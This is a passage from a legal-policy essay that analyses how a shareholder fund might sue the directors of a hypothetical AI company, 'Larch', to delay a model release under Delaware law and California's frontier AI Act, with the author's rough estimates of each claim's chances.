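A board can usually change a policy that it adopted on its own. A charter binds the directors until the company formally amends it, which generally requires a shareholder vote. Anthropic has already rewritten its safety commitments in a way that favours keeping up with competitors over delay, according to Atlas Daily's news summary, *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

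Larch's directors could therefore raise the limit from one escape to five and release the model the next day. The fund would then have to challenge the amendment itself. Changing a safety test just after a model has failed it looks bad, and an email such as "we need this gone before the launch" would help the fund a great deal. But if the directors had recorded a plausible reason for the change, such as a flaw in the test, section 365 would probably protect them.

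A shareholder might be able to show that the policy was part of a bargain. In a 2005 Delaware case, *UniSuper v News Corporation*, institutional investors said they had supported the media company's move to Delaware in return for a promise that shareholders could vote before it extended a takeover defence. The board announced the promise as a policy and later extended the defence without a vote. The judge let the investors' breach of contract claim proceed because they alleged a real agreement and not just a published policy, and the parties then settled. An early investor who had negotiated for Larch's safety test could make a similar argument, but a fund that bought shares on Nasdaq after reading the policy online would find it much harder.

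Legislation gives the fund a better argument. As enacted, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, so the fund could not sue under the Act. But if Larch's test was part of its framework, directors who released a model they knew had failed it would be knowingly breaking the law. Under *Massey*, directors have no discretion to break the law for profit. The fund could therefore accuse them of disloyalty, which is far more serious than a complaint about balancing.

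The Act allows a developer to weaken its framework, but the developer must publish any material change, with its justification, within 30 days. A published test is therefore binding only for as long as the company keeps it. Having to disclose the change may deter some boards from dropping or weakening the test, but it will not stop a board that is determined to do so.

The fund would have the strongest case if the test were in Larch's charter, because directors have no authority to act against the charter. The fund could then ask the judge to enforce the charter without proving that the directors were careless or dishonest. OpenAI's promises to the two attorneys general are also harder to change than an ordinary policy. Companies have a reason to keep exact tests out of their charters, because methods of testing AI change quickly and a test that seems strict today may be useless in two years.

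### Harm that damages cannot repair

Damages are a poor remedy for the worst outcomes of AI, because no director could pay enough to cover the harm and there might be no courts left to award the money. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

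This helps the fund if it asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the release until after a trial. Delaware judges look for a reasonable probability that the claimant will win, a threat of harm that money cannot repair, and a balance of hardship in the claimant's favour. If the laboratory needs another month to finish its tests, waiting would cost Larch some revenue, while releasing an uncontrollable model could be irreversible.

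But irreparable harm does not make up for a weak legal case. The judge would still ask whether the directors had probably breached a duty, and the strategy claim would fail on that question however serious the danger was. Irreparable harm helps the release-test claim much more, because the fund can point to a specific rule and ask the judge only to keep things as they are until someone has checked whether the model passed.

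Larch's directors can also appeal to irreversibility. If they honestly believe that a reckless rival will build a more powerful system first, they can argue that the loss of Larch's lead might be permanent too.

### The case for the defence

Larch's directors can cite several benefits of not slowing development. Their models may speed up medical research or help protect computer networks, and the people who would benefit also count under section 365. Revenue from new models pays for safety research, and the safety staff may need access to a powerful model to learn how to control one. A judge who thinks the board gave these benefits too much weight has no authority to reweigh them.

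The argument about rivals is even stronger. Early in 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models in a dispute over safety limits. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also say that every company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone.

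Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if Larch and its rivals all continue, and 9% if Larch stops and they continue. The fund must then justify the order by a reduction of one percentage point, not ten. With billions of lives at stake, one point would still matter a great deal. But Larch can answer that it is more careful than its rivals and that its withdrawal would raise the risk to 11%. Conitzer rightly treats the decision to start self-improvement as a game in which another party faces the same choice, but a court hearing a claim against one company has only one of those parties before it.

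The appeal court in The Hague reasoned similarly about the fuel that Shell resells. The argument is weaker against the release-test claim. Larch already had rivals when it published the test, so their existence is hardly a reason to ignore the test, though it might be a reason to amend it.

Larch's shareholders may also support the board. If 80% of them had voted for the company's plans, as Shell's did, the judge would wonder why a fund with a tiny stake should overrule them. The vote would carry less weight if the founders controlled most of the votes, because it would mainly show the founders' own views. Shareholders also cannot excuse the company from the law, and they have no special right to accept a danger on behalf of everyone else.

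Finally, Larch can say that decisions about how fast a whole technology should develop belong to elected legislators. Most of the people who want a slowdown seem to agree. In their statement, the employees ask the US government to support an international effort, and do not ask courts to restrain individual companies. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of AI companies want to slow down so that regulation can catch up, but that President Trump has resisted because of competition with China. In the poll they describe, about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. A judge could take that as public support for action, but the respondents want that action to come from the government.

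The fund can reply that legislators may act too late. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, argues that the companies held up regulation for years and so created the race they now say leaves them no choice. Atlas Daily quotes him as saying the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

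That criticism of the companies is fair, but it does not give a company law judge the power to limit how fast an industry develops, so the defence should defeat the strategy claim. The defence is much weaker against the other two claims, where the judge need only decide whether the directors did their job and whether Larch must follow its own rule.

### How likely is each claim to succeed?

The percentages below are the author's rough estimates, because no court has decided a claim like this. The differences between them matter more than the exact figures. The last column gives the chance, as of the day the fund sues, of winning an order that delays training or release.

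| Claim | Assumed facts | Survives dismissal | Wins an order to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The board studied the danger and carried on | 5% | Under 1% |
| Oversight | Board papers show no monitoring system, or a specific warning that the directors ignored | 40% | 3% |
| Oversight | The board has a safety committee and responded to incidents | 10% | Under 1% |
| Release test | Larch releases the model in breach of its current policy | 45% | 20% |
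| Release test | The board weakens the policy first | 10% | 2% |
| Release test | The charter itself contains the test | 80% | 60% |

The oversight claim has a low figure in the last column because it leads to a different kind of remedy. If the board papers were bad enough, the fund might have a one-in-four chance of a settlement that gave Larch a safety committee, an independent expert on the board or a safety team that reports directly to the directors. Any of these could lead to a delay later, but the directors would still decide whether to delay.

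The 20% estimate for the release-test claim assumes that the fund finds out in time. A company can release a model within minutes, and outsiders may not learn that the model failed a test until afterwards. The fund would need an employee willing to speak up, or a policy that requires Larch to publish the results before the release. Even then, the directors could respond to the lawsuit by amending the policy before the judge ruled. The estimate for the charter version is much higher because the directors could not amend the charter alone, though founders with most of the votes could help them.
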